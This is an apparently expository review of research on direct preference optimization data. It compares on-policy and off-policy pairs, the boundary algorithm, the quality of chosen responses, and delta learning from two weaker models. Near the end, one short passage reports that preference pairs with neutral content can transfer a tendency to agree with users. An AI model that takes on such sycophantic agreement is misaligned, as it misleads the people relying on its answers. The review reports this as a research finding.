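A model that usually writes poor answers has few good ones of its own to learn from, so it may learn more from better models' responses. Sun, Li and colleagues tested this in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026) by training three models on on-policy and off-policy data in every possible order.

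### Two rounds of training

Meta had already trained one of the three models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on human preferences. The other two, Zephyr (7 billion parameters) and Phi-2 (2.7 billion), had received only supervised fine-tuning.

The off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback, in which various models answer each prompt. For the on-policy pairs, the researchers used the same prompts and sampled two responses per prompt from the model at the start of each round. PairRM, a small preference model, labelled both kinds of pair, so a difference in labellers can't explain the results. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares each model's answers with GPT-4's.

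| Round 1 | Round 2 | Llama-3 | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Others' responses | – | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own responses | – | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Others' | Others' | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Others' | Own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own | Others' | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own | Own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

In the first round, Llama-3 gained more from its own responses (9.5 points) than from other models' (3.1), while Zephyr gained more from other models' responses (12.7) than from its own (5.6). But once Zephyr had trained on other models' responses, a second round on its own responses added another 12.5 points, while a second round on other models' added only 3.0. Zephyr reached 33.3% when it trained on other models' responses first and its own second, and 22.2% in the reverse order.

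Phi-2 lost 1.6 points with its own responses and gained 0.2 with other models' responses. These changes are too small to support a strong conclusion. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 5% has a standard error of about 0.8 points if each comparison is either won or lost. Zephyr's differences are far larger than this error.

Sun and colleagues explain the results by splitting alignment into two stages. In the first, "preference injection", the model has learned little about what the judge prefers and rarely writes a good response, so diverse data help most. High-quality data help most in the second stage, "preference fine-tuning", when the model already writes some good responses. On this account, Llama-3 was in the second stage from the start, Phi-2 never reached it, and Zephyr reached it by training on other models' responses. This exception differs from the one Tajwar and colleagues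 found, in which offline data suffice because the model already gives good responses often.

### Separating diversity and quality from the source

To test this explanation, the researchers built a control dataset by sampling two responses to each prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These pairs are off-policy for Zephyr, but both responses in each pair come from the same model, as in on-policy data. The responses were also better than UltraFeedback's. In length-corrected comparisons judged by GPT-4 Turbo, a random response from the control dataset beat UltraFeedback's chosen response 58.8% of the time.

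Sun and colleagues use "diversity" to mean the difference in log-probability between the two responses in a pair. This difference varied widely during training on UltraFeedback, but it stayed near zero for Llama-3's pairs, much as it did for on-policy pairs. The table shows how many points Zephyr gained from each dataset.

| Author of the pairs | Gain from the SFT model | Gain after a round on UltraFeedback |
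|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback's various models | 12.7 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3 | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Zephyr itself | 5.6 | 12.5 |

In the first round, Llama-3's pairs helped Zephyr about as much as Zephyr's own, so being on-policy made almost no difference. UltraFeedback's pairs had some other advantage. In the second round, Zephyr's own responses helped more than Llama-3's, but only when the win rates were corrected for length. The uncorrected rates were nearly equal, at 36.9% and 37.0%.

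Diversity is a misleading name for the advantage of UltraFeedback's pairs, because the measure captures the contrast between the two responses in each pair, not how varied the whole dataset is. It also changes as the model learns to tell the two responses apart, so a large contrast may partly result from successful training.

Sampling only two responses per prompt from Zephyr also limited the contrast between chosen and rejected responses in the on-policy data. UltraFeedback instead paired the best of four responses with a random one of the other three, though PairRM later relabelled those pairs. If the quality of a model's responses follows a normal distribution, two random samples differ by about 1.1 standard deviations on average, while the best and worst of eight differ by 2.8. Zephyr might have gained more from its own responses if the researchers had sampled more of them for each prompt.

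### The boundary algorithm

Sun and colleagues also propose a way to decide which data to use. For each prompt, take two responses from the current model and two from the off-policy dataset. A judge compares each of the model's responses with each of the dataset's, which gives four comparisons per prompt. Here is an example with three prompts:

| Prompt | Wins for the model | Wins for the dataset |
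|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 7 |

The model wins 5 of 12 comparisons, a score of 0.42. A score below 0.5 places it in the injection stage, so it should train on the dataset. (The paper describes the score as the dataset's share of the wins, but its interpretation only makes sense if the score is the model's share.) The researchers used 2,000 prompts and estimate that the test takes 3.2% as much compute as one epoch of training.

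The algorithm is designed to find which source is closer to an ideal distribution, one that gives higher probability to whichever response the judge prefers. It assumes that each source gives its own responses a higher probability than it gives the other source's responses, which was true in 84% to 97% of comparisons for the policies tested. Under this assumption, a source ranks two responses the same way as the judge exactly when its own response wins, so counting wins is enough to tell which source is closer.

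The scores predicted the better data in most cases. Llama-3 scored 0.62 to 0.69 and Phi-2 scored 0.23 to 0.25. Zephyr scored 0.40 before training and 0.66 after a round on UltraFeedback. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B always scored below 0.5, and both did better with UltraFeedback than with their own responses.

The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses. Its score of 0.58 favoured training on more of them, but it gained only 5.5 points from doing so, compared with 8.5 from training on UltraFeedback. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the lower quality of Zephyr's responses, which won 46% of length-corrected comparisons with UltraFeedback's. But PairRM had ranked Zephyr's responses higher. The two comparisons used different judges and methods, so the algorithm may have failed because PairRM rewarded something that the final evaluation didn't.

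The algorithm also doesn't account for diversity, which is supposed to matter most in the first stage. Llama-3's responses beat UltraFeedback's, which beat Zephyr's, so the algorithm would very likely have recommended Llama-3's pairs over Zephyr's own in the first round, but Llama-3's pairs gave no advantage. Counting wins identifies the source with the better responses, but those don't always make better training pairs.

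The choice of loss can also make the prediction wrong. With SLiC, Llama-3's win rate rose to 28.9% after a round on UltraFeedback, then fell to 12.7% after a round on its own responses, even though the algorithm's score of 0.66 had favoured those responses. The same sequence with DPO reached 40.6%. Sun and colleagues suggest that the difference between the losses caused the drop, but they don't explain how.

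### The quality of the chosen response

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied quality more directly. They started from the SFT version of Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, and used a reward model to rank five responses to each prompt. They then varied the rank of either the chosen or the rejected response and kept the other's rank fixed. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates for UltraFeedback prompts. The starting model scored 12.7%.

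| Rank of the varied response | Varying the chosen response, with the worst one rejected | Varying the rejected response, with the best one chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 36.5% | – |
| High | 30.9% | 33.6% |
| Medium | 26.7% | 34.2% |
| Low | 25.8% | 34.5% |
| Worst | – | 36.5% |

Changing the chosen response from low to best quality raised its average reward score by 4.0 and the win rate by 10.7 points. Changing the rejected response from high to worst quality lowered its reward score by 5.3, a larger change, but raised the win rate by only 2.9 points.

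Improving the chosen responses also widens the gap between the chosen and rejected response in each pair, so Pan and colleagues tested the two effects separately. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap roughly constant added 7 to 9 points, but widening the gap with the same chosen responses added only about 1 point.

Their explanation starts from the policy that minimizes DPO's loss. If the chosen responses to a prompt follow the distribution $\pi_w$, and the rejected ones independently follow $\pi_l$, this policy is

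$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

When β = 1 and the rejected responses are drawn from the reference policy, the optimal policy is $\pi_w$, the distribution of chosen responses. Pan and colleagues conclude that one shouldn't expect a model to become much better than the chosen responses it trains on.

But β is usually much smaller than 1, and then the optimum can go well beyond the chosen responses. In this example, the rejected responses follow the reference distribution:

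| Response | Reference and rejected | Chosen | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.00003 |
| Fair | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Good | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.96 |

Only 20% of the chosen responses are good, but with β = 0.1 the ideal policy gives a good response 96% of the time. Real training stops well short of this optimum, which may be why the quality of the chosen responses mattered so much in the experiments.

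### When online DPO becomes supervised fine-tuning

Pan and colleagues also study a form of online DPO in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the policy writes only the rejected ones. If the implicit rewards of the two responses are close, every pair has a weight of about one half. The average gradient from the rejected responses is then proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

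The effects of the rejected responses therefore cancel out on average, leaving only the term that raises the probability of the chosen ones, which is supervised fine-tuning. The next term in the approximation adds a weak KL penalty.

The experiments are consistent with this result. Continued fine-tuning on UltraFeedback's best responses reached 35.8% on AlpacaEval, and this form of online DPO reached 37.6%. Offline DPO with the same chosen responses and the worst rejected ones reached 36.5%.

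The result applies when developers already have good responses from another source and use random policy samples as the rejected ones. Ordinary online DPO doesn't reduce to fine-tuning in the same way, because a judge rejects the worse of the policy's two responses, so the gradients no longer cancel.

### Mixing the two kinds of data

Pan and colleagues then added on-policy responses for 10% or 20% of the prompts. They sampled eight responses to each of these prompts from the SFT model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. If this new response scored higher than the dataset's chosen response, it became the chosen response and the old one became the rejected response. Otherwise, the new response replaced the rejected response.

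| Quality of the dataset's chosen responses | No on-policy data | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 34.5% | 39.4% | 39.2% |
| Lower | 25.8% | 27.7% | 27.4% |

Adding a small share of on-policy data to the better dataset clearly helped, but doubling that share brought no further gain. The gain for the weaker dataset may be only about one point, because its baseline appears to come from a run with worse chosen responses. The matching run in the earlier experiment scored 26.7%. Other abilities changed less consistently. With the better dataset, accuracy on school maths problems rose by about one point, while the score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, fell by about two.

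Changing 10% of the pairs raised the win rate by 4.9 points, more than changing the quality of every rejected response had. The source of a rejected response may therefore matter more than its quality, as we would expect from the squeezing effect. But the procedure could also improve some of the chosen responses, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the source. Pan and colleagues changed only a small share of the pairs because earlier work had linked larger shares to unstable training, which is consistent with off-policy samples having a stabilising role in iterative training.

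Their procedure followed the recipe in *Tulu 3* (2024), in which four models from a large pool respond to each prompt and GPT-4o rates each response on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest average rating becomes the chosen response, and a random lower-rated one becomes the rejected response. In the pairs that *Tulu 3* calls on-policy, the SFT model wrote one response and another model wrote the other.

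The final data for the 8-billion-parameter model contained 271,409 pairs, of which 19,444, about 7%, were on-policy in this sense. In an ablation using the same prompts, the developers compared fully off-policy pairs, pairs that always included one response from the SFT model, and a mixture of the two. Including the model's own responses improved the average score. The ablation doesn't separate pairs in which the model's response was chosen from those in which it was rejected. Its responses were presumably rejected more often than chosen, because they were compared with those of much larger models, so many of these pairs would have contrasted a better response with a mistake the model itself tends to make.

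The quality of the other models' responses also mattered. Results improved when the developers kept the prompts of existing datasets but generated new responses with more recent models. Whether the data helped could also depend on the loss. With UltraFeedback, ordinary DPO lowered an early model's average score from 55.7 to 55.2, while a length-normalized version raised it to 57.3 at its best setting.

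*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compared five open datasets under identical training. Tülu 3's pairs raised a Llama model's average on one set of benchmarks from 62.9 to 66.3, while UltraFeedback raised it to 64.3. For a Qwen model, which wrote none of Tülu's on-policy responses, Tülu's advantage over UltraFeedback was only 0.5 points. The advantage might be smaller because the on-policy data was missing, but Qwen also started from a higher score and had less room to improve.

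### Learning from two weaker models

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can improve by learning from the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, even if neither is better than what it already writes.

The first demonstration of this used the number of bold headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 on average. Fine-tuning on responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4, but DPO with responses with three headings preferred to those with two raised it to 81.1. The model had learned to write more headings but not when to stop, and it turned almost every word into one. Reversing the preference reduced the average to 1.1.

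They then replaced Tülu 3's preference data with pairs from two small models of the same family. They always labeled the larger model's response as chosen, so the method needed no judge. This rule agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5% of the pairs they checked. The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks after DPO.

| Preference pairs | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Score of Tülu 3 after DPO |
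|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B preferred to 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B preferred to 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B preferred to 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's original data | Various models | 63.0 |

Neither response in the new pairs came from the model being trained, and no model larger than 3 billion parameters was used to make the pairs. Training on them still matched the results of training on Tülu 3's much more expensive data.

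Simple classifiers show why this can work. Suppose three of them answer yes-or-no questions using weighted sums of many features. The student is right 79.5% of the time, and two teachers are right 70.5% and 59.7% of the time. When the student learns to prefer the better teacher's answers over the weaker one's, its average update follows the difference between the teachers' weights. This difference points partly towards the correct weights, because the better teacher is closer to them. In an example where the three classifiers make unrelated errors, a small step raises the student's accuracy to 79.8%. A step five times as large lowers it to 76.5%, because the student also picks up the teachers' errors. Geng and colleagues prove that improvement is likely when there are many features and training stops at the right time.

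Geng and colleagues tested 21 pairs of Qwen models and found that results improved as the quality gap between the paired models' responses grew to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Training on two of the pairs, in which the 72-billion-parameter Qwen was preferred to the 32- or 14-billion one, made the model worse. Both the preferred and rejected responses in these pairs became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that both were much better than the model's own responses, so DPO taught it to avoid good behaviour. Scoring responses against the model's average, as GRPO does, would have marked both as good.

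These results seem to conflict with those of Pan and colleagues, who trained the same SFT model and found that the quality of the chosen responses mattered most. Geng and colleagues find that quality matters until the chosen responses are about as good as the model's own, and hardly matters after that. Part of the explanation may be that small models often write decent answers to ordinary prompts. GPT-4o rated the 3-billion-parameter Qwen's responses 3.98 out of 5 on average, not far below the 4.44 for Tülu 3's chosen responses. Two models from the same family may also write in a similar style, so the difference between them has more to do with quality.

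### Olmo 3 and the limits of a single pair

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a later family of open models whose developers used delta learning. For the Dolci Think DPO dataset, they took completions that no longer gave a useful training signal by themselves and paired them with much worse ones. This recipe makes the rejected response as poor as possible, whereas Tülu 3's recipe uses the best of four responses as the chosen one.

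The squeezing effect is a risk when a strong model is trained on poor responses that it would rarely write itself. But a small model's wrong answers may consist of simple, predictable sentences to which a larger model also assigns high probability.

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found that preference data from only two models often works much less well than data from a mixture of models. OLMo 2's preference data, which comes from such a mixture, raised Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct's average score by 3.2 points. Five datasets, each built from one pair of models, raised it by only 0.6 points on average, and the best of them by 1.3. Preferring Qwen3-32B's responses to Qwen3-0.6B's added just 0.2 points, so a large difference in size wasn't enough. Geng and colleagues had matched the results of OLMo 2's data with a single pair of models, but they trained a larger model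 that had received only supervised fine-tuning.

Two models can also differ in more than quality. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that preference pairs with neutral content can pass on a tendency to agree with the user. Its experiments include delta-learning data with chosen responses from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 and rejected ones from the 0.6-billion version. Mixing sources might reduce this risk, because any one pair of models would have less influence.

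### What the source can stand for

On-policy and off-policy data can also differ in quality, variety and contrast. Other models' responses were better than Zephyr's own and contrasted more within each pair, so Zephyr's first-round results don't show that an outside source is useful in itself. Llama-3's results don't show that being on-policy is useful in itself either, because its own responses were better than the other models'. Yan and colleagues' mathematics experiments had the same problem.

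But these differences can't explain everything. In Tang and colleagues' replay experiment, shuffling removed most of the online advantage on three of the four datasets, even though the responses and their pairings stayed the same.

A cleaner comparison would match a model's own pairs with other models' pairs on the quality of both responses, and vary only how likely the responses are under the policy. The control dataset from Sun and colleagues comes close, because its pairs had a similar contrast in log-probability to Zephyr's own. But Llama-3 wrote better responses, so the benefit of higher quality could have hidden any harm from being off-policy.
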